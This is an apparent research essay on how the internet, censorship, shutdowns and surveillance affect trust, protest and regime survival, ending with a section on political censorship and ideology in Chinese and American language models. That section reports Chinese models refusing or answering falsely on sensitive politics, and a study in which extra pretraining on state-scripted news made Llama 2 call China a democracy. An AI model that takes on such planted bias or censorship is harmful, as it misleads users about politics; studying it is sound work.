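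| The two computers open a connection, which either can end with a "reset" message | A server drops a faulty connection | Equipment at the border sends both computers forged resets |
| Routers pass the data along and can give some of it priority | An operator puts phone calls ahead of downloads | A provider slows a site until people give up on it |

Encryption hides the contents of a page, but the first message of a connection usually still names the site, so a filter can read the name and break the connection. In February 2008 Pakistan's main telecoms company tried to block YouTube by announcing a false route to it. Other networks accepted the route and passed it on, which made YouTube unreachable in much of the world for about two hours.

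Data can only route around a censor if another route exists, so governments try to limit the number of international gateways. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), the latest annual survey by the American organisation Freedom House, reports that in July 2025 Kyrgyzstan's president ordered every provider to send its foreign traffic through ElKat, a company the state had nationalised that month. Private ownership offers little protection against censorship. *Empowering activists or autocrats?* (Rød and Weidmann, 2015) gives the example of Telenor, a Norwegian company that censored content in Thailand on the orders of the junta that seized power in 2014.

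China's Great Firewall has filtered foreign sites at the country's borders since 2003. In a draft of *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) report that it blocked 161 of the world's 1,000 most visited sites, including nine of the top 20 news sites. The state doesn't need a firewall for domestic sites because it can punish their owners, so platforms such as Weibo and WeChat filter keywords and delete posts themselves. Elected governments also make platforms remove content. Since February 2026, India has given social media companies three hours, down from 36, to remove anything the authorities flag.

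People miss a blocked site less if they have a substitute. In 2017 the ten most visited sites in China were all domestic, compared with five of the top ten in Taiwan and four in Hong Kong. Substitutes also make it less disruptive to cut off everything else. In September 2025 the Russian government began a register of services that providers should keep running during shutdowns, including state media and a state-owned messaging app.

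The filters don't have to be perfect. Chinese users can get past the firewall with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends encrypted traffic through a computer abroad. Chen and Yang note that the government cut off some cheaper VPNs during important political meetings but usually chose not to disrupt VPNs as thoroughly as it could have, presumably because businesses needed them. A total shutdown is much cruder than filtering. In January 2011, Egypt's government had internet providers withdraw nearly all their routes, which kept most of the country offline for five days. President Mubarak still resigned two weeks after the shutdown began.

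### Trust in government

*3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) is the largest study of the internet's effect on trust. 3G was the first generation of mobile networks that let people browse freely and watch videos on their phones, and it reached different regions of the same country in different years. The study compared changes in opinion across 2,232 regions of 116 countries, using surveys of 840,537 people from 2008 to 2017. In the average region, 39% of people gained coverage over the decade. This reduced confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51%.

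Several checks suggest that 3G caused the fall. Approval did not change before coverage arrived. The older 2G network, which carried little more than texts, did not reduce approval, and 3G did not affect confidence in the local police, whom people can judge without the internet. Lightning also provided a natural experiment. It damages mobile equipment, so 3G spread more slowly where strikes were frequent, especially in poorer countries. The estimate based on lightning also showed a fall in approval, and in the poorer half of countries it was about two and a half times as large as the ordinary estimate.

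Guriev and colleagues found no effect of 3G on government approval where governments censored the internet, although 3G gave more people internet access there too. Among countries with an uncensored internet, approval fell more where the state controlled newspapers and television. In the eight least corrupt countries, including Denmark, Japan and the United Kingdom, 3G increased approval.

The explanation seems to be that people learned whether their government was more or less corrupt than they had believed. When corruption incidents rose by one standard deviation, the share of people who thought the government was clean fell by 2.9 percentage points in regions with full 3G coverage. In regions without it, the share fell by 0.4 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Citizens of countries with unusually honest governments may instead have read about scandals abroad and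 concluded that their own politicians were not so bad.

Censorship may not be the reason the estimated effect is zero in countries that censor the internet, because those countries differ from others in many ways. People in repressive countries may also hide their opinions from interviewers. An experiment in Beijing helps address both problems.

Chen and Yang (2019) recruited about 1,800 university students and set aside 331 who already used tools to get past the firewall. They randomly gave 963 of the others a free VPN for 18 months. For the first four months, 650 of these students also received newsletters about blocked news sites and then quizzes, which paid $2.50 for an answer they could find on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition.

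Free access alone had little effect. Nearly half of the students never used the VPN, and fewer than 5% of those without the newsletters and quizzes used it to read foreign news, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary of the experiment. Fear doesn't seem to have been the main reason, since most used it to view pornography at least once even though they knew the service kept logs. Students who received encouragement went from reading almost none of the *Times* to 5.6 minutes a week, and they continued after the payments stopped. About 23% of the newly exposed students later paid to keep their access. As a group, they trusted the government 21.3% less than students without exposure did, and more of them planned to study abroad, but they were no more likely to plan to protest.

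Chen and Yang also tested whether students hid their distrust of the central government. They asked half of the students directly whether they trusted it, and 68.9% said no. The other half said only how many statements in a list they agreed with, which concealed each student's view of the government. Their answers implied that 69.7% did not trust it. These students were not hiding much in 2015, though older or poorer people might have been more cautious.

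The regime stayed the same in this experiment, so the change in trust must have come from what the students read. This supports the idea that censorship itself matters. But few students looked for foreign news until somebody paid them to, which suggests that years of censorship had left them with little idea of what they were missing. If China removed the firewall, trust might not fall for some time.

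For trust, the verdict is "different size" between countries with and without censorship, and "opposite direction" between the least corrupt countries and most others. The second result rests on only eight countries. It still holds after adding the next five, but adding the fourteenth, the United States, reduces the effect to zero. Another difficulty is that *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2023), which covered 496 articles, found that falling political trust was more evident in established democracies. But many of those articles report only correlations, and people who already distrust politicians may spend more time online.

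### Protest

In December 2011, Russians in many cities protested against fraud in the parliamentary election. In *Social Media and Protest Participation*, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020) tested whether VK, Russia's most popular social network, had contributed to the protests. They could not just compare cities with many and few VK users, because people in cities more prone to protest might also have been more likely to use social media.

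The researchers used near-random variation in where VK's first users came from. Pavel Durov launched VK in 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University, and first invited other students there, who then drew in friends and relatives at home. A city that happened to send more students to the university in Durov's years therefore got a head start, and it still had more users in 2011. Cities that sent more students a few years earlier or later had no such advantage, so the researchers could separate the effect of VK from that of having many students in Saint Petersburg.

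Of the 625 cities in the study, 133 had a protest on the first weekend after the election. A 10% increase in a city's VK users, say from 10,000 to 11,000, raised the probability of a protest by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%. (These figures are from the original article, which was followed by a corrigendum in 2023.) VK use in 2011 did not predict where people had protested before the network existed, either in the last years of the Soviet Union or in 2005.

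VK increased the vote for the government's side in 2008, 2011 and 2012, and posts on the network were on average not hostile to the regime. It did not make people angrier with the government, and its main effect was probably to help people who were already angry to organise. News of the fraud circulated on both VK and Facebook, but larger cities whose users were split between the two networks had fewer protests, since people on different networks could not easily coordinate. A technology can therefore increase support for a government while also making its opponents a greater threat to it.

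Organising was already easy in most democracies, so the internet should add less there. *From the Web to the Streets* (2017) compared countries and found that internet use made protests more likely in autocracies but not in democracies. However, in a 2019 book on cities in more than 60 autocracies, Weidmann and Rød found that wider internet access made protests less likely to start, perhaps because governments could stop them early, but helped those that did start to continue. The best verdict for protest is "different size", though whether the internet encourages or discourages protest within autocracies may depend on how well the government controls the network.

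That control can change, as it did at VK. Durov left in 2014 after refusing to give the security service data on Ukrainian protest groups, and people close to the government took over the company. VK is now one of the services that Russian providers are supposed to keep running when the state shuts down the rest of the internet.

### Polarisation

Enikolopov and colleagues found no sign that VK increased political polarisation in Russia. In established democracies, however, the evidence suggests that social media does increase it. Stephan Lewandowsky, a co-author of the review of 496 articles, said in the University of Bristol's *New international study concludes digital media can fuel polarisation and populism* that social media causes more polarisation in countries such as the United States.

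Experiments give mixed evidence on whether Facebook polarises people. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid randomly chosen Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 elections, and their views on policy became less polarised. A much larger experiment before the 2020 election found almost no effect. Neither experiment could measure the effect of everyone leaving, since participants still lived among Facebook users, and a few weeks away may not undo the effects of years of use.

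Elections in Europe give clearer evidence on populism. Guriev and colleagues studied 102 parliamentary elections in 33 democracies. In an average region, the spread of 3G reduced the governing party's vote share by 4.7 percentage points. It raised the share of right-wing populists by 4.6 points and of left-wing populists by 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing. The exposure of corruption can explain why governments lost votes, but it doesn't explain why only populists gained them.

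The evidence on polarisation itself only weakly supports "different size". Researchers have studied polarisation mostly in the United States and Europe, and people have less reason to tell a survey which side they are on where parties can't compete freely.

### Survival of the regime

Rød and Weidmann studied 81 autocracies between 1993 and 2010 and found that internet use grew faster where the press was more censored. Each extra ten points of censorship on a 100-point scale went with about 0.35 percentage points more growth a year, after adjustment for income, civil war and other differences. This is substantial, because on average only about 5% of people in these countries were online. If the internet threatened autocracies, those most afraid of free speech should have been the slowest to build it. The researchers suspect that these governments instead expected to control the network and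 benefit from it.

They also found no sign that the internet made autocracies more or less likely to become democratic. Between 2006 and 2010, nine autocracies with little internet use moved toward democracy and none moved away from it. Among those with more internet use, five moved toward democracy and six away.

The finding of "no sign of an effect" is weak because regimes seldom change. The standard error in Rød and Weidmann's main estimate implies that ten more internet users per hundred people could have reduced or increased the odds of a democratic change by about 40%, and either effect would be important. Their data also end just before the Arab uprisings, when few people in most autocracies had smartphones.

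Later internet shutdowns show what governments fear, though they don't settle the matter. Access Now's *When repression meets resistance* (2026) counts a record 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024. Russia's total is probably far too low, because the campaign group had confirmed only 17 of what may be hundreds or thousands of local disruptions. Myanmar had the most shutdowns, 95, because of military rule and war. India came second with 65, although it holds competitive elections.

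Regimes differ more in how far they go. Kenya's government cut off the internet for about seven hours during protests over taxes in June 2024, according to Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2025* (2025), and local groups have challenged four shutdowns in the High Court. In January 2026, Iran's government imposed a near-total shutdown for 20 days while its forces killed thousands of protesters. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran the following month, the government kept most people offline for about 88 days, the longest national shutdown Freedom House has recorded. By May, Iranian companies were offering access to the global internet at five times the usual price to customers who agreed to surveillance. Elected governments have held back partly because someone could stop or punish them, and partly because few have faced a comparable threat.

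Shutdowns can also fail. Sheikh Hasina's government in Bangladesh cut off the internet during a student-led uprising in 2024 and fell that August. In September 2025 Nepal's elected government blocked 26 social media platforms, and protesters forced the prime minister to resign within a week. The rulers of Iran and Tanzania combined shutdowns with mass killing and stayed in power. Tanzania's blackout lasted five days during the October 2025 election. It is hard to say how much the shutdowns contributed to these outcomes, because governments impose them when already in danger.

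Bangladesh comes closest to a case where the regime changed and the technology stayed the same. Under the interim government that replaced Hasina, the country had its first year without an internet shutdown since 2016, and Vesteinsson reports that, for the second year running, it improved more than any other country surveyed. The interim government still banned Hasina's party from the February 2026 election, and more than 280 journalists faced politically motivated charges that May. The government also inherited the equipment Hasina had used, much as Hitler inherited the Weimar government's radio stations.

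The evidence doesn't justify any of the three verdicts for regime survival. The estimates for autocracies are too imprecise, and the elections studied in democracies show only that the internet can reduce a governing party's vote, not that it can end democracy.

### Whether it is too early to tell

Defenders of the 1990s forecast can reply that these studies cover only a few years, while regimes may take decades to change. The printing press had been in use in Europe for more than sixty years when Luther began the Reformation. People who grow up with the internet may expect more of their rulers than their parents did, and a survey from the first decade would not detect that.

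A simple calculation lends this reply some support. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of 50 autocracies has a 2% chance of becoming a democracy in any year, and that the internet raises the chance to 2.5%. After 30 years, about 27 would have become democracies with the internet and about 23 without it. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of four, so even a 25% increase in the yearly chance could go undetected for 30 years.

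But Clinton and Reagan expected a much larger effect, which should be visible by now. China has been connected since 1994. The share of the world's people who use the internet rose from about one in six in 2005 to about three in four in 2025. *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) reports that, over roughly the same period, the share living in countries that Freedom House rates as free fell from 46% to 21%. Most of that fall comes from Freedom House's decision in 2021 to downgrade India, and these figures don't show that the internet caused any of it. They do show that some autocrats have withstood the internet.

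There is also little sign so far that the effect builds up over time. Guriev and colleagues found that 3G affected approval about as much at the end of their decade as at the beginning. But VK affected protests only in cities where its use had passed a certain level, and Chen and Yang calculated that sensitive news would reach every student if all of them were encouraged as those in the experiment were. If effects have thresholds like these, a regime may not be safe even after a long quiet period.

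Researchers may never be able to measure the effect over fifty years, because nearly every country now has the internet and perhaps only North Korea is left as an unconnected country for comparison. The technology has also changed. Iranians who could reach only approved domestic sites in the spring of 2026 used the same protocols as people in Estonia, which Freedom House ranks as the freest country online, but could reach very little of what Estonians could.

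## Surveillance technology from the Stasi to 2026

The equipment that filters a country's internet can also record what people read online. Before such equipment existed, East Germany's communist government relied on people to watch other people. By 1988 its secret police, the Stasi, had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 informers, according to the BStU, the agency that kept the Stasi's files after reunification. The country had about 16.4 million people, so roughly one in 180 worked for the Stasi and one in 87 informed for it. Informers kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on friends, colleagues and neighbours.

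*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) estimates how Stasi spying affected people after the Stasi had gone. Informers who actively spied made up 0.12% of the population in one county and 1.03% in another. Comparing these counties directly could mislead, because the Stasi may have recruited most heavily where people were already discontented. The paper therefore compares neighbouring counties on opposite sides of district borders. The central government made nearly all policy, but the Stasi's district offices decided for themselves how to watch their districts, so these neighbours could have the same policies and very different numbers of informers. The paper also predicts each county's share of informers from the average in the rest of its district, which reduces the influence of local discontent.

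One standard deviation more spying meant about one extra informer per 700 inhabitants. People who had lived with that much more spying trusted strangers a tenth of a standard deviation less when surveyed in 2003 and 2008. They also earned €84 a month less and spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed. These estimates assume that nothing else important changed at the district borders, which is plausible because the districts had little power over anything else.

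### What automation saves

A ruler has to pay human watchers and trust them. Xu points out in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2020) that a large bureaucracy of agents may itself threaten the dictator. Obedience matters even more when surveillance has failed and a crowd is in the street. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, even though the Stasi had informers throughout the opposition. The police and soldiers in the city did not attack, and a month later the Berlin Wall opened.

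Rulers don't have to pay surveillance software a salary, and it can't join the protesters. If it identifies organisers early, a ruler needs only a few officers to arrest them and may never have to order an army to shoot. Digital surveillance may also do less damage to society than informers did. *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (Xu, 2020) reports a survey experiment with more than 500 students at two Chinese universities. Digital and in-person surveillance both discouraged civic participation, but digital surveillance was less likely to reduce people's trust in one another or in the regime.

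China still relies on human watchers more than this argument suggests. At the Stasi's ratio of employees to population, it would need 8.4 million secret police. Minxin Pei, a political scientist who studied the system through local yearbooks, told Kuo (2024), in *The Sentinel State*, that the main domestic security agency probably has about 100,000. But Pei credits this mostly to the Communist Party, which has universities, state companies and neighbourhood committees do much of the watching. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), he estimates that ordinary informants make up 0.7–1.1% of the population, close to the East German share.

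Pei also notes that people can defeat much of the technology by wearing a mask or leaving their phone at home. Around politically sensitive dates, officials may still assign five people to watch one person. The two main blacklists hold between 7.3 and 12.7 million names, so watching everyone on them this closely would take 36 to 64 million people, but China has only about 2 million uniformed police. Cameras let officials keep some watch on the rest, but Pei thinks the system could be overwhelmed if another 1% of the population began to protest.

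### Face recognition and unrest in China

Police recruitment offers some evidence that machines replace watchers. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that Chinese police forces hired fewer people in the year after they bought face-recognition software, and that more of the new recruits had desk jobs. The study's main question was whether the software reduces unrest.

The researchers combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records. When unrest in a prefecture, an area roughly the size of a large county or small province, rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of face recognition rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Police tend to buy the software where they expect trouble, so simply comparing places with and without it would give a misleading estimate of its effect.

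Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at the weather, which no police force chooses. Protests are more likely in some conditions than in others, and the researchers asked whether the same weather led to less unrest where the police already had more software. With everything in standard deviations, they estimated:

effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × (software already bought)

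In a prefecture with an average amount of software, the value in the brackets is 0, so the effect is 0.92. One standard deviation more software reduces the effect to 0.69, a cut of a quarter. Cameras alone made no difference, but software and cameras together cut the effect by about half. Software that hospitals, schools and other non-police bodies bought did not measurably reduce unrest, so the result probably doesn't just reflect efficient local government.

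The estimate has a standard error of 0.12, so chance could just about explain it, but the evidence is somewhat stronger after adjusting for income, population and government revenue. Police software purchases, unlike the weather, were not random, so a force that bought software may also have become more repressive in other ways. The researchers do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

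The regime's demand for police technology to control protest also helped the industry and influenced what firms could later sell to other customers. A firm that won its first police contract from a prefecture with recent unrest had produced about ten more software products within two years, an increase of 48.6%. Some of these were for shops and other commercial customers. The firm also became three times as likely to start exporting.

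Xu studied an earlier system, the Golden Shield, which linked police databases to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations. If someone on a blacklist booked a train to Beijing to complain about local officials, the system alerted the police, who could stop the journey. In Xu's theory, a dictator who cannot tell determined opponents from mildly unhappy citizens has to keep everyone fairly content, for instance with welfare and hospitals. Once surveillance identifies the determined opponents, the dictator can save money by arresting them and spending less on everyone else.

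The government introduced the Golden Shield at different times in different places, so Xu could compare about 2,860 counties before and after they got it. Police, prosecutors and courts received between 3.6% and 11.6% more money in counties that had finished the first phase by 2005, depending on the method. A county's spending on welfare grew by about 31 million yuan less than it otherwise would have, and its spending on security by about 29 million yuan more. There was no clear effect on education spending. Counties that got street cameras in a later phase detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year, a large increase relative to the average of 0.13.

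Xu identified the early finishers from a list of about 40 prefectures that had won ministry awards for their work. Keen police forces may have attracted more money anyway, but spending in the two groups had followed similar trends before 2006. The difference in political prisoners had disappeared by 2017, perhaps because the police had already arrested most active dissidents or the others had learned to hide.

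Theorists disagree about whether such effects will last. The game-theoretic model in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (2021) suggests that new technology may strengthen autocrats even though it also helps their opponents to organise. In *State surveillance and collective dissent*, Nandong argues that surveillance can frighten people into silence, but can also stimulate dissent when citizens have public information to coordinate around. The Chinese evidence fits the first view better, but China also restricts the public information that dissent depends on in Nandong's argument.

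Together, these studies make it likely that surveillance technology helps the Chinese government control its people. They do not show whether it favours autocracy in general, because they do not compare China with any democracy.

### Collection in democracies

Democracies also collect more data when collecting it gets easier. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was gathering records of most Americans' phone calls, including who called whom, when and for how long, in a program that had begun in 2001. The Stasi would have needed a huge number of clerks to compile such records, but phone companies already kept them for billing, so the NSA only had to copy them.

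The government said that the programme stopped terrorists. In 2014 an official oversight board found no case in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the programme was illegal, and Congress ended it within weeks. Its smaller replacement cost about $100 million over four years, produced useful new information twice, and closed in 2019. Elections and courts did restrain the programme, but only after a leak exposed it, following twelve years of secrecy.

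Other programmes survived, including the NSA's collection of foreigners' messages from American companies under Section 702, which also brings in messages from the Americans they write to. Congress renewed the law in 2018 and 2024. In a ruling made public in January 2025, a federal judge in New York held that the FBI should have had a warrant before searching this material for information about a US resident, but let his conviction stand. Britain responded to Snowden's leaks with a 2016 law that openly authorised bulk collection and added judges to the approval process. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2021 that Britain's earlier rules had violated privacy, but accepted that states may intercept messages in bulk if they have proper safeguards.

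Face recognition has spread in much the same way. *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), by the political scientist Steven Feldstein, found that 75 of 176 countries used AI for surveillance. By 2022 his count was 97 of 179. In the first count, 51% of liberal democracies used it, compared with 37% of closed autocracies, probably because democracies are richer on average. The count does not measure how much each country watches or why. But if the outcome is whether the state collects more as the cost falls, the best verdict is "same effect".

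However, what happens to the people under surveillance differs between regimes. London's police scanned more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025, looking mainly for people wanted by the police or courts, and made 962 arrests. In Moscow in 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police apparently identified him from online photographs and found him using the metro's cameras, and he was fined. He won his case at the European Court of Human Rights in 2023, but Russia had left the court's jurisdiction the year before.

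People harmed by surveillance can more often force a change in democracies. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after software wrongly matched his driving licence photo to a shoplifter. He sued, and in 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and agreed not to arrest people on a software match alone. Chinese citizens have some protection from companies but no comparable protection from the police. Guo Bing, a law lecturer, won a case that made a wildlife park delete his face data.

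The European Union went further with its AI Act, which has banned police from using live face recognition in public places since February 2025, with exceptions such as searches for missing people and suspects in serious crimes. The Act exempts national security altogether. The United States has no comparable national law. In 2025, American immigration officers began using a phone app to identify people in the street by their faces. Federal agencies also buy location data from commercial brokers, often without a warrant.

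### Who buys from China

Governments of many kinds buy surveillance technology from the same suppliers, so exports make it possible to separate the developer from the deployer. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) compiles 1,636 announced sales of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China made 250 and the United States 215. The table gives the average number of purchases per country among the world's 100 largest economies.

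| Seller | Buyer is a strong democracy | Buyer is a weak democracy or autocracy |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Strong democracies bought more than twice as much in total, so this was not mainly a trade among dictators. But strong democracies are also richer and buy more of most things, so Beraja and colleagues compared surveillance AI with 16 other categories of advanced goods, such as robotics and genomics. Relative to those goods, weak democracies and autocracies were slightly more likely than strong democracies to import surveillance AI. China's sales were skewed toward weak democracies and autocracies by about 22 percentage points, while American sales were not skewed either way.

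Unlike strong democracies, weak democracies and autocracies also bought more surveillance systems from China in years of unrest, though not in the years just before. Their purchases coincided with a decline in the quality of their elections, including more harassment of the opposition. No such decline was found in strong democracies that bought Chinese systems.

This points to "different size" for the quality of elections, with an effect near zero in strong democracies. The evidence is weak because a government that fears losing power may both buy cameras and harass its opponents, so elections might have deteriorated just as much without the cameras. The data also come largely from company announcements, which cover cameras well because firms are happy to advertise them, but leave out sales that buyer and seller both want to hide.

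Countries can buy Chinese surveillance equipment without becoming like China. Many British councils have bought cameras from Hikvision, a Chinese company that also supplied the police in Xinjiang, where the government has detained very large numbers of Uyghurs. Britain's main worry has been that Beijing might gain access to the cameras, and in 2022 ministers told departments to stop installing them at sensitive sites. Similarly, Pei argues that autocracies can buy cheap, proven equipment that improves their surveillance, but cannot import the party organisation that makes China's system so effective.

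Nor do autocracies depend on Chinese suppliers. As Xu notes, the Golden Shield itself ran on networking hardware from Cisco, an American company.

### Pegasus and its buyers

Spyware allows a closer test because very different governments have obtained the same product. Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, can take over a phone without its owner clicking on anything, then copy messages and switch on the microphone. Israel, which holds competitive elections, must approve every export.

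| Deployer | Known targets | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Dissidents abroad, including the satirist Ghanem al-Masarir | He sued in London, where a court awarded him about £3 million in January 2026 |
| Poland | Krzysztof Brejza, who ran the opposition's 2019 election campaign | The governing party lost power in 2023, and the new government opened investigations |
| Spain | Catalan separatists, 18 of them with a judge's approval | The head of the intelligence service lost her job in 2022 |

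All three governments used Pegasus on political opponents, which supports what *Domestic Digital Repression and Cyber Peace* observes, that digital repression is not limited to authoritarian states. The victims' options differed far more. Polish voters could remove the government responsible, while al-Masarir had to rely on the courts of another country. "Different size" seems to be the right description of spyware's effect on opponents. These cases are known because researchers examined the victims' phones, so they may not be typical of how each government used the software.

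Feldstein and Brian Kot counted 74 governments that bought spyware or tools for searching phones between 2011 and 2023. Of these, 44 were autocracies and 30 were democracies, and 56 bought from firms based in or connected to Israel. Autocracies were able to get the technology even when its developers were in a democracy.

Developers can still impose some limits. NSO says that no customer can use Pegasus against American phone numbers. Germany's federal police bought a version with some functions switched off to comply with German law. In 2021, after revelations about abuse, Israel reportedly cut the list of countries to which its firms could sell such tools from 102 to 37. A supplier has most control when it stores the customer's data on its own computers, because it can then cut off service, which a company that has sold a camera outright cannot do. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some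 services to an Israeli military unit that had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers.

Courts can also act against developers. In May 2025, a California jury ordered NSO to pay WhatsApp about $168 million for hacking some 1,400 users. The judge later reduced the punitive part to about $4 million but banned NSO from attacking WhatsApp again. In Greece, a rival product, Predator, was used against journalists and politicians. A court convicted four people connected with its sale in February 2026, but a prosecutor had already cleared the intelligence service.

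Governments can reverse their own restrictions too. In 2023 President Biden restricted federal use of commercial spyware, and his administration then paused a $2 million contract between the immigration service and Paragon, another Israeli-founded company. The service revived the contract in August 2025. Earlier that year, WhatsApp reported that Paragon's software had targeted about 90 of its users, including an Italian journalist. Italy's government admitted using the software on migrant-rescue activists but denied targeting the journalist.

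### When the government changes

Poland was already becoming less democratic when it bought Pegasus in 2017. The governing party had taken control of the constitutional court and state television, and ran the prosecution service through the justice minister. Judges approved surveillance requests without knowing what the software could do. The government used Pegasus on 578 people over the next five years. During the 2019 campaign, state television broadcast doctored messages from Brejza's phone, and the governing party won. Nobody knows whether the messages affected the result. The government had already weakened the safeguards that might have stopped the hacking.

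In March 2025, Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary banned events like Budapest's annual Pride march and allowed police to use face recognition to identify people who attended. Hungary already had the cameras and the photographs from identity documents, so parliament could repurpose them within days. More than 100,000 people marched that June anyway, and the police announced that they would not fine them. Face recognition makes it easy to identify people in a crowd, but punishing that many people still takes officials and political will.

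Governments can put old data to new uses without any change of regime. Many immigrants without legal status in the United States pay taxes, and for decades the tax agency had assured them that it would not pass their details to immigration officers. In April 2025 it agreed to share them, and it later handed over about 47,000 addresses. A federal judge blocked the practice that November, but in February 2026 an appeals court declined to block it in a separate case. One of the bodies meant to notice such problems, the oversight board that had examined the NSA's phone records, had been left with one member after President Trump dismissed three in January 2025.

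The danger of surveillance databases, like that of Weimar Germany's centralised radio, depends on who may take office later. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a government hostile to civil liberties taking power is 1% a year. Over thirty years, the chance is about 26%, and databases can easily last that long.

The most abrupt change in who controlled surveillance technology happened in Afghanistan. American forces and the government they supported had collected fingerprints, iris scans and photographs from a large part of the population, partly to keep insurgents out of the army. When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, they captured some of the scanners and inherited government databases, including payroll records of about half a million soldiers and police. Some Afghans have since reported that the Taliban used biometric records to look for former soldiers and officials,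 though how often is unclear.

A new government cannot inherit records that its predecessors destroyed. In 2018 the NSA deleted every call record it had collected under the 2015 law, because phone companies had sent it some records it had no right to hold.

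## How AI models from different countries differ and what they share, 2023 to 2026

The nearest evidence on AGI comes from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers usually train these models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, mostly from the internet. In post-training, the developer adjusts the model so that its answers and actions score well on the developer's tests. A government can therefore influence a model by controlling what people publish or by telling developers what to test for, and China does both.

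### Censorship and the developer's country

Chinese rules that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before release, and 238 services did so in 2024. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, measured how models answer under these rules. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, 100 times each. Many of the questions were about protests, dissidents or other subjects that the government censors online.

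| Model, with the year of the test | Developer's country | Refusals when asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan, 2023 | China | 60% |
| DeepSeek, 2025 | China | 36% |
| Ernie Bot, 2023 | China | 32% |
| ChatGLM, 2023 | China | 10% |
| Five Llama and GPT models, 2023 and 2025 | United States | 0–2.8% |

Some answers were also false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner who died in Chinese custody, as a Japanese scientist. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate. The rate was 6–10% for the American models, and the Chinese models BaiChuan and ChatGLM did no worse than that.

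All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American developers. This suggests that censored Chinese training text doesn't fully explain the Chinese models' refusals, since it should make any developer's model refuse far more often in Chinese. Lower capability doesn't explain them either, because the Chinese models refused much less often on 30 less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, which refused least of the four, was also the only one whose tested version came out before the rules took effect. That is consistent with regulation increasing refusals, but it is a single model, and Pan and Xu warn that their study can't prove the rules caused the refusals.

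CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that language mattered more in Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in November 2025. The model agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI counted agreement, whereas Pan and Xu counted refusals, so the two results are compatible. Moonshot may also have censored the model most carefully in Chinese, the language that Chinese officials check.

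In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) looked for political leanings indirectly, by asking 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in whichever of the six official United Nations languages each model supported. They then showed each model its own description in a new conversation and asked how favourable the writer seemed to be towards the person described. American models writing in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably. Chinese models writing in Chinese were mostly more favourable to Soviet, Russian, North Korean and Chinese leaders.

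That comparison varies both the developer and the language, and some of the difference may come from the grading, because each model graded its own text. Models also differed within each country, so the "creator" whose ideology a model reflects is partly a company. Google's Gemini was more favourable than xAI's Grok to people associated with equality and the environment, while Grok was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty. In China, Baidu's model was more favourable to China and Russia than Alibaba's, perhaps because Baidu sells mainly to Chinese customers.

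Elected governments also put pressure on developers. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet a standard of "ideological neutrality". A company that ignores the standard can still sell its model to everyone else, whereas a Chinese company that ignores the 2023 rules can lose its whole domestic market.

The best verdict is "different size" if the outcome is how much a user can learn about Chinese politics, because even heavily censored models answered some of the sensitive questions accurately. These studies measure what models write, not how it changes readers' opinions.

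### State media in American models

A government can also influence models that it doesn't regulate. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, collected about 730,000 Chinese news articles that the state had scripted or selected. They then searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text that developers use for training, and found 3.1 million documents that shared long passages with these articles. That is 1.64% of the Chinese part of the collection, and about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would not remove most of them.

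Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model by giving extra pretraining to Llama 2, an American model trained on little Chinese text. After only 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democratic country. Other Chinese text had a weaker effect.

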